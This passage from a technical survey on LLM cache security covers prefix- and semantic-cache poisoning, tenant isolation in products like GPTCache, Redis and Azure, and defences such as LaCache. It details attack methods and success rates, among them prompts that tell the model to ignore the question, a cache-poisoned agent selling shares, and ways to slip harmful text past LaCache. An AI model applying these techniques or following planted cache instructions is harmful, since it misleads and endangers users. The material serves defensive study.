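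VeilKV checks the code before it decrypts anything. It rejected all 493,640 attempts to use a block with the wrong model, owner or request, or one whose data had been changed or cut short. Answers from vLLM with VeilKV exactly matched those from an unprotected server. However, VeilKV ties each private block to one request, which is stricter than a prefix cache needs. Before a user's next message could reuse blocks from earlier in the conversation, the service would have to protect them again for the new request.

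VeilKV's main problem is speed. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama on an A100, it took a median of 494 ms to restore the tensors of 512 to 767 tokens, compared with about 50 ms for KV-Cloak. The test used 32-bit numbers, so the time might fall to about 250 ms with 16-bit tensors. Recomputing 640 tokens would take only about 35 ms at the speed Addagada measured for a similar model on the same type of GPU. VeilKV in its present form would therefore probably take more time than the cache saves.

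VeilKV encrypts on the CPU and has to move the data to and from the GPU. Its times work out at about three seconds per gigabyte, close to the AES result that Luo and colleagues reported. Faster encryption seems possible, since processors with built-in AES instructions can encrypt several gigabytes per second.

*PipeLLM* (2024) tries to keep encryption from delaying requests on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. These GPUs have a confidential mode that encrypts all data moving between the CPU and GPU with AES-GCM, which includes an authentication code. The paper identifies this encryption as the bottleneck when an engine swaps tensors to CPU memory, so PipeLLM predicts which data the GPU will need next and encrypts it in advance. The encryption protects the tensors during the transfer, but not in a storage system afterwards.

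*Here is a GIFT* (2026) describes a system in which a trusted monitor keeps swapped-out tensors in protected memory instead of encrypting them. The serving engine cannot access this memory, and the monitor records which user owns each block. This suits a server that runs out of GPU memory, but a storage pool shared by many servers would need a different solution.

Nobody seems to have published a tampering test of keyed codes on such a shared pool. The VeilKV tests ran on one machine with simulated key hardware, on the assumption that an intruder could not restore the system's records to an earlier state. Until someone tests a complete system, operators who keep KV tensors in remote storage should strictly limit who can write to it. If they cannot, recomputing the tensors is safer than loading them.

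## Why semantic cache keys collide, and what separating users does

Sound keys prevent collisions in a prefix cache, but a semantic cache is designed to match different questions, so an attacker only has to plant a question close enough to the victim's.

### Why matching paraphrases rules out collision resistance

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, describe the keys of a semantic cache as fuzzy hashes, which map similar inputs to the same entry. Two prompts, p₁ and p₂, match under this rule:

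sim(f(p₁), f(p₂)) ≥ τ

Here f turns a prompt into its embedding, sim measures how similar two embeddings are, and τ is the threshold.

A semantic cache needs similar keys for prompts with similar meanings, but a cryptographic hash is designed so that changing one bit of the input flips each bit of the output with a probability of 50%. Cryptographers call this the avalanche effect. A cache whose keys had this property would never match "recommend a comedy movie" with its paraphrase "give me suggestions for a comedy movie".

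A small change in wording usually moves an embedding only a little, so attackers can tell whether the change brought them closer to a target and approach it gradually. They can't do this with SHA-256, because its avalanche effect means that even a small change in the input produces a very different hash.

The conflict shows only that paraphrases have to collide. Every collision would be harmless if embedding models placed two questions close together only when they had the same answer, but current models don't achieve this. In *Cache LLM Responses*, a guide from the database company Redis, a cache set to match loosely matches "What is the capital of the country where Nice is located?" to a stored question about the capital of France. The stored answer is right here, but changing one word of the new question, "Nice" to "Milan", would make it wrong.

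Some experimental systems, called semantic KV caches, have the same weakness. They use a similar kind of key to look up KV tensors instead of finished answers. They divide the embedding space with random planes, and two prompts match if their embeddings lie on the same side of every plane.

### A lower bound on wrong hits

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a high hit rate can make wrong answers unavoidable. Let h be the share of queries that hit, and c the share of all queries for which the cached answer is correct. Then:

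share of hits that are wrong ≥ 1 − c/h

Suppose 40 out of 100 queries hit the cache, and a cached answer would be correct for 30 of the 100. Even if all 30 are among the hits, the other 10 hits return a wrong answer, so at least 25% of hits are wrong. If some of the 30 miss, the share of wrong hits is higher.

If the hit rate in this example were 20%, the bound would be below zero and so useless, even though all the hits could still be wrong. The bound also doesn't involve an attacker, so it shows the danger of loosening the threshold to get more hits, but not how easily someone can cause a collision on purpose.

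Amazon Web Services' *Best practices* gives rough hit rates for similarity thresholds, from about 25% at 0.95 to about 90% at 0.75. It recommends 0.95 for medical, legal and financial applications and 0.75 for large volumes of repetitive questions. At a 90% hit rate, some hits must be wrong unless the cache holds a correct answer for at least 90% of queries. If it holds one for only 60%, at least a third of hits are wrong.

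Operators can't copy these thresholds to every product. In Azure API Management, a gateway for controlling access to APIs, a lower value is stricter. Microsoft recommends starting at 0.05 and warns of mismatches above 0.2, so a setting of 0.95 would be extremely loose.

### How often planted answers reached victims

Zhang and colleagues tested their attack, CacheAttack, on 50 ordinary questions from Natural Questions, a public set of search queries. For each question, they wrote a prompt containing malicious instructions and added text that brought its embedding close to the question's. They sent this prompt first, as an ordinary user could, and then asked the victim's question.

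The table shows the attack hit rate, the share of victims' questions that returned the planted entry. In one version, the attacker checked each attempt on the target cache. In the other, the attacker first checked attempts on a local stand-in and used the target only to confirm them.

| Cache | Checked on the target | Checked on a stand-in first |
|---|---|---|
| GPTCache, an open-source library | 86.9% | 83.1% |
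| Semantic KV cache | 85.8% | 80.4% |
| AWS | 80.6% | 78.2% |
| Azure API Management | 88.3% | 86.7% |

None of the questions matched the malicious prompts without the added text. With only 50 questions, the differences between the services are too small to mean much. On GPTCache, 81.1% of victims' questions received an answer that followed the malicious instructions. The paper attributes the gap between this and the 86.9% hit rate to the model's safeguards, which blocked some instructions before an answer entered the cache.

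The attack hit rate stayed between 81% and 85% with five different language models behind GPTCache, because the cache decides on a match before the question reaches the model. The similarity threshold for GPTCache was 0.8, and the attack gradually became less effective as the threshold rose to 0.9.

The rates may be overestimates for popular questions in a busy cache. If someone has already asked the victim's exact question, that entry is a closer match than the planted one. But if the attacker plants an entry first, it can keep the exact question from being cached, since a cache normally stores a new answer only after a miss.

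Planted entries can do more damage when an AI agent acts on cached results. In a test where the cache stored the agent's tool calls and their results, 90.6% of attempts hit, and the share of correct answers fell from 87.0% to 3.2%. In a separate demonstration, a user asked a financial agent about market news, and the agent placed an order to sell 5,000 shares.

#### Hiding the embedding model

To test whether an operator can stop the attack by keeping the embedding model secret, Zhang and colleagues prepared attacks with one model and used them on caches that ran another. All four models are small and publicly available.

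| Model in the cache | Attack prepared with MiniLM | Prepared with GTE | Prepared with E5 | Prepared with BGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 93.4% | 80.1% | 55.9% | 50.7% |
| GTE | 78.6% | 92.1% | 60.4% | 56.1% |
| E5 | 54.2% | 58.3% | 94.0% | 86.9% |
| BGE | 49.8% | 52.6% | 81.7% | 93.1% |

Attacks transferred best between similar models, but they succeeded about half the time even with the least successful pair of models. Keeping the model secret therefore makes the attack less reliable but does not prevent it.

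### Why a salt does not separate tenants

A different salt gives the same text an unrelated key in a prefix cache. In a semantic cache, the service would have to add the salt to the text before computing the embedding. If two tenants asked the same question, their inputs would differ only in the salt, and the embeddings could still be similar enough to match. Addagada therefore excludes semantic caches from the protection that KVGov's salts provide.

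Zhang and colleagues tested a related defence, in which the cache adds a random five-token secret to every prompt before embedding it. The secret was meant to make the attacker's stand-in less accurate. The whole cache used the same secret, so the test did not measure whether salts can separate tenants. The table shows how far the attack hit rate fell.

| Position of the secret | GPTCache | Semantic KV cache |
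|---|---|---|
| Before the prompt | 19.2 points | 10.8 points |
| After the prompt | 9.5 points | 8.3 points |
| In a labelled field before the prompt | 21.0 points | 10.7 points |

Even the largest reduction left the attack hit rate above 60%. The paper does not report how the secret affected legitimate paraphrases.

Giving each tenant a different, much longer secret might push different tenants' embeddings further apart, but it would probably also cause more wrong hits. GPTCache's *Release Note* (2023) warns of this problem when a long fixed prompt comes before a short question. The fixed text can dominate the embedding, so different questions from the same tenant look alike.

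A salt does work in any part of the key that must match exactly. In a semantic KV cache, the service could add the salt after the planes have assigned the prompt to a region. The gateway vendor TrueFoundry compares only the last message by similarity and requires a hash of the rest of the request to match exactly. A tenant identifier in the hashed part would separate tenants as a salt does in a prefix cache.

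### Searching only the tenant's own entries

Both Addagada and Zhang and colleagues recommend limiting each search to the tenant's own entries. The cache stores an owner, uᵢ, with every entry i. A question with embedding k from tenant u then hits only if some entry meets both conditions:

uᵢ = u and sim(k, kᵢ) ≥ τ

The first condition requires an exact match, so an attacker can't satisfy it with a near match. A planted question is never a candidate in another tenant's search, however similar it is to what that tenant asks. The same rule stops one tenant from probing for another's questions, because a tenant's probes can hit only its own entries.

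Separation is also necessary when nobody is attacking. In an example from Redis, two users ask, in almost the same words, for the phone number linked to their own account. No similarity threshold can distinguish these questions, because the right answer depends on who is asking.

Separating tenants doesn't prevent wrong hits among a tenant's own questions. Amazon Web Services' *Multi-turn conversation caching* gives the example of "Tell me more", which can refer to a different subject in each conversation. The guide suggests including recent messages in the text that the cache embeds.

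#### Filtering before or after the search

The cache can filter entries by owner before searching for the nearest one, or it can search every tenant's entries and then discard those that belong to other tenants. Both methods keep other tenants' answers out of the reply if the filter works, but filtering after the search can lose valid hits and leak information.

Suppose 50 tenants have each stored an answer to nearly the same question, and the cache retrieves the five nearest entries before filtering them by tenant. If all 50 are about equally close, a tenant's own entry is among those five only 10% of the time. In the other 90%, the service calls the model even though the tenant already has a usable answer. An attacker could cause this by planting five entries that are closer to the victim's question than the victim's own entry is.

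The lost hits can also reveal what other tenants ask about. An attacker could store a question and then ask a slightly different version of it. If the second question misses although it is well within the threshold, other tenants have probably stored at least five closer ones. The attacker can infer from the slow reply that they have been asking about that subject, but never sees their answers. Retrieving more entries makes this less likely, and filtering first prevents it, because other tenants' entries no longer take up places in the results.

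Products based on Redis can filter entries by tenant before searching for the nearest one. Redis describes a single query that does both, and Amazon Web Services gives a similar query for ElastiCache, its managed in-memory store. Amazon's example inserts the user ID into the query text, so the application should take the ID from its own login system and not from anything the client sends.

A separate index for each tenant separates users more firmly, since a search of one index can't return entries from another. Separate indexes take more work to manage when there are many tenants. Tenants on the same database may still share memory, and with the eviction setting that AWS recommends, adding one tenant's entries can evict another's.

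### What the products do by default

Most of these products can separate users, but only one does so unless the operator asks for it.

| Product | Default | How to separate tenants |
|---|---|---|
| GPTCache | all users of a cache object share entries | give each tenant a separate cache object and storage |
| RedisVL, Redis' Python library | all users of a cache share entries | tag each entry with its owner and filter every lookup |
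| Redis LangCache, a hosted service | a search covers the whole cache | add the tenant as an attribute when storing and searching |
| Azure API Management | no separation by user | set the vary-by element to a user or group ID |
| AWS ElastiCache | a search without a filter covers all users | filter by user or session in the query |
| Apache APISIX, an open-source gateway | separate entries for each route, not each customer | include the authenticated customer in the cache key |
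| TrueFoundry | separate entries for each user or virtual account | add namespaces if one account serves several tenants |

GPTCache's sessions do nearly the reverse of isolating tenants, although according to the code's documentation a session can "isolate the context of each connection". The default check accepts a cached entry only if the current session has *not* used it before. A user who repeats a question therefore gets a new answer, while other sessions can still receive the old one.

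A developer can replace the check with one that accepts only the tenant's own entries, but GPTCache runs the check after searching the whole index, so the problems of filtering after the search remain. Giving each session its own data manager, which handles storage, doesn't help either, because the search uses the cache object's data manager.

In RedisVL, the application must supply the owner's tag both when it stores an entry and when it looks one up. If it omits the tag when storing, a filtered lookup misses, which takes extra time but reveals nothing, whereas a lookup without the filter searches everyone's entries. Microsoft's *Security Filters*, which covers a searchable document store rather than a cache, compares a query without the user tag to an administrator having full access. Applications should therefore send all lookups through one function that rejects any request without a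 tenant ID.

LangCache has the same problem with missing attributes. Redis's *Use the LangCache API and SDK* also warns that a deletion request without attributes deletes every response in the cache, so omitting them by mistake could remove all tenants' entries.

Azure's vary-by setting is optional. Microsoft's set-up example uses the caller's subscription ID, which separates subscriptions from each other. An application that sends all its users' questions under one subscription also has to supply a user ID to separate them.

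### How many hits separation loses

Zhang and colleagues expect per-user caches to have fewer hits, more model calls and more duplicate entries, but they don't measure any of these, and neither does Addagada for semantic caches. The Alibaba logs can't supply these measurements because they show how often identical blocks of tokens return, not how often people ask the same question in different words.

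The loss could be very large for a help desk. Suppose 1,000 customers each ask three questions, chosen at random from 100 common ones. Assume the cache recognises every paraphrase, the answers don't depend on who is asking, and nothing expires. The cost column uses Amazon Web Services' example price of $0.015 per model call.

| Who shares a cache | Expected hit rate | Model calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
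| All 1,000 customers | 97% | 100 | $1.50 |
| Companies with 20 customers each | 25% | about 2,260 | $34 |
| Nobody | 1% | about 2,970 | $45 |

Each lost hit also makes the user wait longer. In a small test by Redis, a simple question took 1.35 seconds without the cache and an average of 0.04 seconds with it. Memory is much less of a concern than it is with KV tensors. AWS estimates 4 to 6 KB per entry, so even 2,970 separate entries would take up less than 20 MB.

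A personal assistant should lose far less, because many of its answers depend on the user and were never safe to share. It can also still reuse some answers from each user's own history. BEE's engineering guide, *Semantic Caching for LLM Applications*, cites an analysis of ChatGPT logs for MeanCache, a semantic cache designed around individual users. The analysis found that 31% of queries resembled an earlier one in the same session. That is roughly the largest share of queries a per-session cache could answer, but it doesn't show how many more hits a shared cache would have had.

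A help desk could avoid most of the loss by keeping two caches. One would hold answers to common questions and accept entries only from the operator, and the other would hold each customer's own entries. The operator could fill the first from a prepared list of questions and answers, which GPTCache can import. All customers could read the common answers, but an attacker couldn't plant one there, and a hit would reveal nothing about what other customers had asked. The operator would still need to choose a strict threshold, since an ordinary question can match the wrong common answer.

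## Checking a semantic cache answer before storing or serving it

To keep the savings of a fully shared semantic cache, an operator can let every tenant add entries and try to catch the planted ones. The service can run a check when it stores an answer, when it looks for a match, or after a match, just before it sends the cached answer. Later checks can use more information, because the service has both the victim's question and the answer it is about to send only after a match, but they also delay every hit.

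### How easily planted answers spread on three public clouds

*When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to plant false answers, as an ordinary user, in semantic caches that the researchers set up on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Azure and Alibaba Cloud. They assumed no knowledge of the embedding model or the similarity threshold. Each planted prompt began with the victim's question, which made it similar to that question without any tuning. The rest of the prompt used a direct request, misleading background information or an instruction to ignore the question to make the model give the attacker's answer.

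The table shows how often the victim's question then returned the planted answer, with 500 attempts for each figure.

| Rest of the planted prompt | AWS | Azure | Alibaba | GPTCache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 79% | 85% | 92% | 84% |
| Misleading background | 76% | 90% | 77% | 78% |
| Instruction to ignore the question | 87% | 91% | 93% | 94% |

Victims could get the planted answer even if they worded the question differently from the attacker. In a test on GPTCache, the researchers reworded each of 20 questions in 20 ways, and 95.7% of the new versions also returned the planted answer.

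Deleting entries quickly is a weak defence. Alibaba's cache keeps an answer for only ten seconds by default, but an attacker can resend the prompt each time the answer expires. That takes about 8,600 requests a day, which cost roughly $0.90 by the paper's estimate. A service could notice one account repeating the same prompt that often, though an attacker could spread the requests over several accounts.

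Alibaba confirmed the risk and said it would add a warning to its documentation. AWS and Azure were still investigating when the paper came out.

### Screening prompts before the cache stores them

The earliest check looks for suspicious prompts and keeps their answers out of the cache. One common signal is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens:

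perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(token t | all earlier tokens))

If the model gives every token a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20. Text that an attacker has tuned automatically often looks like gibberish and has a much higher perplexity. Zhang and colleagues suggest refusing to store such prompts, but they only plot the perplexity scores and do not report how many planted entries a filter would catch.

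Wu, Wang and colleagues tested three existing defences. The first is a perplexity filter. The second rewords each prompt and checks whether the new version is still close enough to the victim's question. The third takes a vote among three classifiers trained to recognise prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions). The table shows the share of planted prompts that each defence caught when the attacker did not know the embedding model.

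| Rest of the planted prompt | Perplexity | Rewording | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 100% | 6% | 34% |
| Misleading background | 100% | 34% | 0% |
| Instruction to ignore the question | 100% | 95% | 95% |

The perplexity filter caught every harmful prompt only because it flagged so many prompts, nearly four in five of which were harmless. The paper combines misses and false alarms in an F1 score, where 1 is perfect, and the three defences averaged 0.37, 0.53 and 0.50.

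The filters fail because a planted prompt can be harmless to the person who sends it. Someone who supplies a false news report and asks a question about it should get an answer based on that report. The answer becomes harmful only when the cache serves it to someone who never saw the report.

False alarms matter less in a filter that decides what to cache than in one that blocks requests, because the user still gets an answer even if the cache doesn't store it. An operator can therefore use a fairly strict filter, but one that rejects a large share of ordinary prompts would leave the cache with little to reuse.

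### Stricter thresholds and better embeddings

The simplest change at lookup is to require a closer match. In *Cache Me, Catch You*, Wu, Ying and colleagues simulated a customer service system on GPTCache, with 100 customers asking to cancel a subscription. An attacker had filled the cache with prompts whose answers recommended a competitor. At the default similarity threshold of 0.8, an average of 66% of the customers' requests hit a planted entry. Writing 500 such prompts cost about $0.75.

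With 500 planted entries, the attack hit rate fell sharply once the threshold rose above 0.75, though the hit rate for legitimate entries also fell. By contrast, the attack by Wu, Wang and colleagues worked about equally well at every threshold up to 0.95 and became much less effective only above that.

The difference probably comes from how each team wrote its prompts. Wu, Ying and colleagues had a language model guess how customers might phrase a request, while Wu, Wang and colleagues copied the victim's question into the prompt. A stricter threshold helps against guessed wording, but an attacker who targets a well-known question doesn't have to guess. AWS expects a hit rate of only about 25% at a threshold of 0.95, so a threshold strict enough to stop copied questions would also eliminate most of the savings from caching.

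Better embedding models help somewhat. Wu, Ying and colleagues compared three from OpenAI and found that text-embedding-3-large matched fewer planted entries than the other two, mainly while the cache was still small. It costs 6.5 times as much as text-embedding-3-small.

The text that the cache embeds also matters. Some applications retrieve documents, add them to the user's question and use the whole text as the cache key. Two different questions can retrieve the same documents, which makes their keys more similar. In the customer service test, this raised the average similarity from about 0.77 to 0.83, and 100 planted prompts worked about as well as 500 had before. A cache can avoid this by comparing only the questions for similarity and requiring the retrieved documents to match exactly.

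#### vCache's guarantee

vCache, a semantic cache from 2025, learns a separate threshold for each stored entry and keeps the overall share of wrong answers below a limit that the operator chooses. The guarantee assumes that questions arrive independently from one fixed distribution, whereas an attacker chooses questions on purpose. It is also an average. With a limit of 1%, a cache could return 100 wrong answers to 10,000 questions and stay within it, even if all 100 went to people asking the one question that an attacker had targeted.

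### Matching groups of questions

A single planted entry has less influence if the cache compares a new question with a whole group of earlier ones. Afiffy, Fakhr and Maghraby (2026), in *Enhancing adversarial resilience in semantic caching for secure retrieval augmented generation systems*, propose SAFE-CACHE, which works this way:

1. At scheduled updates, it embeds each past question together with its answer and groups similar pairs.
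2. It finds groups that seem to mix several subjects, embeds their members again with a model trained to separate misleading near matches, and regroups them.
3. A small language model adds paraphrases to groups with fewer than five members.
4. The average embedding of each group becomes its key. A new question hits if its similarity to a key is at least 0.80.

The researchers added 900 misleading question-answer pairs to 1,800 legitimate ones. Of the misleading pairs, 14.3% ended up in a legitimate group, compared with 52.8% for a cache that works like GPTCache. Grouping by question alone, without the answers, raised the 14.3% to 32.7%. When GPT-4.1 wrote the misleading pairs, 20.3% ended up in a legitimate group, compared with 59.2% for the GPTCache-like system.

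These figures count contaminated groups, not wrong answers served. In a separate lookup test, 8.0% of the misleading questions hit the cache, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and the cache's precision was 78.0%. According to the paper, precision falls and attack success rises as the threshold gets stricter. That is hard to reconcile with the combined score, which the paper reports as peaking at 0.80 rather than at 0.50, the loosest threshold tested.

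The misleading pairs were also fairly mild. A typical one asked where the 2023 Super Bowl took place instead of the 2022 one. Afiffy and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows how the system works and could, for example, submit enough similar pairs to dominate a group.

The scheduled updates make it much slower for an attacker to tune an entry, because the attacker can't find out immediately whether it has worked. Grouping 1,800 pairs took about 24 seconds, and lookups were no slower than before. However, the cache can't reuse the answer to a newly popular question until the next update.

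### Comparing the stored answer with the new question

After a match, the service can check whether the stored answer fits the question it is about to answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues do this by measuring the perplexity of the stored answer y given the new question x:

perplexity of y given x = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(yₜ | x, all earlier tokens of y))

A paragraph about Mount Fuji is ordinary text by itself, but surprising as an answer to a question about the highest mountain in the world. In a test with 100 questions, the check caught 81% to 85% of planted answers when the attacker did not know the embedding model and 90% to 100% when the attacker did. Between 82% and 93% of its alarms were correct. Its F1 score averaged about 0.87, far higher than the scores of filters that look only at prompts.

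The perplexity check works best when the right answer is a well-known fact. If someone asks for the best virtual reality headset, praise for an obscure brand is a natural reply, so its perplexity can be low. Covert advertising, one of the more obvious reasons to poison a cache, is therefore among the hardest attacks for the check to detect.

Wu, Ying and colleagues instead had a 7-billion-parameter language model check whether each match preserved the meaning of the question and introduced nothing misleading. This cut the average attack hit rate from 66% to 27%. GPTCache has accepted the filter as an option, and operators can choose the model and write its instructions.

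The review adds 0.2 to 3 seconds before the first token, a range the paper takes from a public listing of model response times. In the small Redis test, a hit saved about 1.3 seconds. A 0.2-second review would preserve most of that saving, while a 3-second review would make a hit slower than having no cache. The paper does not report how many legitimate hits the filter rejects, so its effect on savings is unknown.

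### How LaCache checks the start of a fresh answer

An attacker controls the planted prompt but can't control how the model would answer the victim. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LaCache*, use this to check each match:

1. When the cache stores an answer, it also stores a key computed from the embedding of the answer's first 20 tokens.
2. When a new question matches an old one, the model writes the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer.
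3. The cache compares the two openings. If they are similar enough, it returns the stored answer.
4. If they are not, the model finishes the fresh answer, and the cache stores that as a new entry.

For example, suppose a parent asks whether a child can take aspirin, and an attacker has planted a reassuring answer in the cache. The parent's question and the attacker's prompt have a similarity of 0.825, which passes the usual threshold of 0.80. But the planted answer and the opening of a fresh answer have a similarity of 0.611, below the threshold of 0.70 for openings, so the service writes a new answer.

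To save time, a small draft model proposes the 20 tokens and the main model checks them all in a single pass (speculative decoding). On two H100 GPUs, a draft component built into the main model cut the time per check from 108.5 to 68.6 ms. A separate 0.8-billion-parameter draft model cut it to 50.0 ms but took up some of the GPUs' memory.

#### The two assumptions and the theorem

LaCache comes with a proof that it detects certain attacks. Let y be the genuine answer, y* the planted one, and d the distance between two embeddings, defined as 1 minus their similarity. Two texts with d greater than δ match with probability less than p₂.

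The first assumption, semantic separability, is that the planted answer differs substantially from the genuine one:

d(y, y*) > δ / C, for some C between 0 and 1

The second, prefix coherency, is that the difference already shows in the first k tokens:

d(first k tokens of y, first k tokens of y*) > ε^(m−k) × d(y, y*)

Here m is the length of the shorter answer and ε is a number between 0 and 1. The more of the answer the check leaves out, the smaller the difference it can count on. If both assumptions hold, LaCache detects the attack with a probability of at least 1 − p₂ as long as:

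k > m − ⌊log_ε C⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. The proof combines the two assumptions to show that the openings must be further apart than ε^(m−k) × δ/C, which is at least δ once k is large enough.

The paper does not give values for C and ε, so take C = 0.8 and ε = 0.99 as an illustration. For BGE, one of the two embedding models tested, δ is 0.30. If the shorter answer has 50 tokens, the calculation is:

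1. The full answers must be more than 0.30 / 0.8 = 0.375 apart.
2. log_0.99 0.8 is 22.2, which rounds down to 22.
3. k must be greater than 50 − 22 = 28, so the check needs at least 29 tokens.
4. With 29 tokens, the openings are more than 0.99^21 × 0.375 ≈ 0.304 apart, just above δ.

With the same values, a 256-token answer would need a 235-token check, and a 20-token check would be enough only for answers of up to 41 tokens. The theorem therefore does not by itself justify a 20-token check for long answers.

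The measured openings differed more than these illustrative values require. Among pairs where both answers were longer than 20 tokens, the distance between the openings averaged 93% to 101% of the distance between the full answers. But most answers were short (the shorter one in each pair had a median length of 20 tokens), so this is weak evidence about answers that run to several paragraphs.

### How LaCache compares with other checks

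Liang and colleagues tested LaCache against CacheAttack and the three kinds of prompt that Wu, Wang and colleagues used, with extra text tuned to bring each prompt closer to the victim's question. The attack hit rates in the table count only prompts that had already made the model produce the intended answer. The last column shows how often legitimate paraphrases still hit the cache.

| Check | CacheAttack | Direct request | Ignore the question | Misleading background | Benign hit rate |
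|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Perplexity of the prompt | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Perplexity of question and answer | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| Language model as judge | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| LaCache | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.93 |

The judge easily detected CacheAttack's prompts because they can contain a question unrelated to the victim's. The other prompts include the victim's question word for word, which made them much harder to distinguish from legitimate ones. The judge also took 152 ms per check, more than twice as long as LaCache with its draft model.

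Checking the perplexity of question and answer did far worse in Liang and colleagues' test than in Wu, Wang and colleagues' own. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the attacks, which they had tuned to read fluently. That explanation is not entirely convincing, because the original check compares the stored answer with the victim's question, so the wording of the planted prompt should not matter. Liang and colleagues' version scores the question and answer together, so it may not be the same check.

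LaCache was least effective against prompts containing misleading background, which can lead the model to imitate the style of the genuine answer. But only 112 of 500 such prompts produced the intended answer in the first place, so LaCache let through about 3% of all attempts.

The researchers also tuned prompts to imitate the opening of the genuine answer. None of 200 such attempts succeeded with CacheAttack, and four of 200 succeeded with prompts that told the model to ignore the question. An attacker can keep trying new prompts, but the researchers estimate that it would take 125 to 164 of them, all matching the victim's question, to have a 50% chance of one succeeding.

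The benign hit rate fell from 0.93 to 0.88 when answers varied more, either because the model chose its words more randomly or because people wrapped the same question in different small talk. With MiniLM, a smaller embedding model, the rate was 0.85 to 0.86.

Checking only the less certain matches would preserve more hits. When LaCache skipped the check for questions with a similarity of 0.90 or more, the benign hit rate rose to 0.98 and attack hit rates stayed below 0.01. However, the attacks in this test were tuned only until they reached a similarity of 0.85, and an attacker who knew about the exemption could aim for 0.90 instead.

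### What the check costs

Liang and colleagues estimate the average GPU time per question as:

cost = e + h × q + (1 − h × a) × D

Here e is the cost of embedding and lookup, h the share of questions that match a stored one, q the cost of checking an opening, a the share of matches that pass the check, and D the cost of a full answer. The paper's main estimate is that LaCache keeps 73% to 97% of the savings of an unprotected cache. This assumes that LaCache never rejects a legitimate match (a = 1). The last column of the table repeats the calculation with the measured pass rate of 92.8%.

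| Questions that match | Answer length | Savings kept, all matches pass | Savings kept, 92.8% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 128 tokens | 73% | 66% |
| 50% | 256 tokens | 86% | 79% |
| 70% | 512 tokens | 93% | 86% |
| 90% | 1,024 tokens | 97% | 89% |

In the first row, a full answer takes 74.0 ms of GPU time. An unprotected cache reduces the average to 52.5 ms, saving 21.5 ms. LaCache reduces it to 58.3 ms, saving 15.7 ms, or 73% as much. Rejecting 7.2% of matches adds 0.3 × 0.072 × 74.0 = 1.6 ms to LaCache's average, which lowers its saving to 66% of the unprotected cache's. Reusing the 20 tokens from a rejected match would recover a little of the added time.

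LaCache is a poor choice for very short answers because its check generates most of the answer anyway. With 32-token answers and a 92.8% pass rate, nearly half of all questions would have to match before LaCache saved anything compared with having no cache. With 128-token answers, 1.5% would be enough.

### Attacks that LaCache misses

An attacker can avoid the check by having the model give a correct answer first and add the harmful part afterwards. In the most successful version, which worked in 34 of 200 attempts (17%), the harmful text typically began at token 43 of a 61-token answer, well after the part that LaCache compares. The same prompts without tuned text succeeded about 15% of the time, so an attacker doesn't need to know the embedding model.

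Liang and colleagues consider these answers implausible. In 29 of the 34 cases, the complete correct answer came first, and the harmful part often contradicted it. This is less reassuring for other kinds of harm, because an advertisement or a link to a fraudulent website can follow a correct answer without contradicting it, and an AI agent might act on an instruction at the end of a text. Checking more tokens would help only until the attacker asked for a longer correct answer.

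Subtle misinformation is a more basic problem because the theorem covers only planted answers that differ substantially from the genuine one, and a false answer can differ by a single word. The paper gives two examples, using the models for which it sets the threshold for openings at 0.70.

| Question | Planted answer | Similarity of questions | Similarity to the genuine opening |
|---|---|---|---|
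| What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney | 0.968 | 0.824 |
| At what temperature does water boil at sea level? | 80 °C | 0.893 | 0.827 |

These examples are meant to show that false answers are less similar to the genuine opening than correct ones, which score 0.969 and 0.952. But both false answers score well above the default threshold, so LaCache would still serve them. A threshold of 0.83 would stop both but also reject many more legitimate matches, whose average similarity is only 0.87.

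Liang and colleagues argue that subtle misinformation is harder to plant and of limited use to an attacker. However, Wu, Wang and colleagues attacked with short, plausible wrong answers written by a language model, and succeeded in most attempts on all three clouds. LaCache's main tests used a wider mix of harmful answers, such as advertising and refusals, many of which differ much more from the genuine answer.

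The same weakness affects personal data. In Redis's example of two users asking for their own phone numbers, the stored and fresh answers may differ only in the digits, so LaCache could give one user's number to the other. LaCache also doesn't hide cache hits, because a match that passes its check still returns much faster than a fully generated answer.

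## Combining the layers and testing the result

Each defence protects one part of a request's path, so a service with both a semantic cache and a prefix cache needs several. A mistake in one defence can also make another ineffective.

### One request through both caches

Suppose an electricity supplier runs a support assistant on its own servers. It keeps finished answers in a semantic cache and calls the model only when none of them fits. Every prompt for the model begins with the same 2,000-token system prompt, followed by the customer's record and the conversation so far. With every defence in place, the service handles a question like this:

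1. The gateway authenticates the customer, removes any salt or tenant name that the client sent, and derives the customer's own salt from a secret key.
2. The application searches the semantic cache, but only among answers that this customer may see.
3. If a stored question matches, the application checks the stored answer against the new question and returns it. The model never runs in full.
4. If nothing matches, the application builds the prompt, with the shared text first and the private text after it.
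5. The router chooses a server, taking the salt into account.
6. The engine computes the block keys with SHA-256 and the salt, and looks them up.
7. It verifies the tensors it finds and computes the rest.
8. The gateway removes the cached-token count from the reply and, if the service hides timing, delays it.
9. The application decides whether to store the new answer, and for whom.

Salting the prefix cache in step 6 doesn't help if the semantic cache in step 2 searches every user's answers, because a hit there returns a stored answer before the request reaches the engine.

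The same request can also take different routes through one product. Sun and colleagues found that the gateway Sub2API kept customers apart when it used its Grok adapter, but its general OpenAI adapter passed on a cache key that customers shared, so one customer could read another's cache state. When two gateways were chained, the inner one could overwrite the customer identity that the outer one had preserved.

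### What each defence covers

The table shows what kind of evidence supports each defence. "Measured" means someone ran an attack or caused a fault on a real engine or with real models. "Simulated" means the result comes from a model of the cache. "Argued" means the protection follows from the design but has not been tested in either way.

| Defence | Reconstruction | Confirmation | Hash collision | Altered tensors | Semantic poisoning |
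|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prefix-cache namespaces | measured | measured | argued | uncovered | uncovered |
| SafeKV | measured | measured | uncovered | uncovered | uncovered |
| CacheSolidarity | measured | uncovered | uncovered | uncovered | uncovered |
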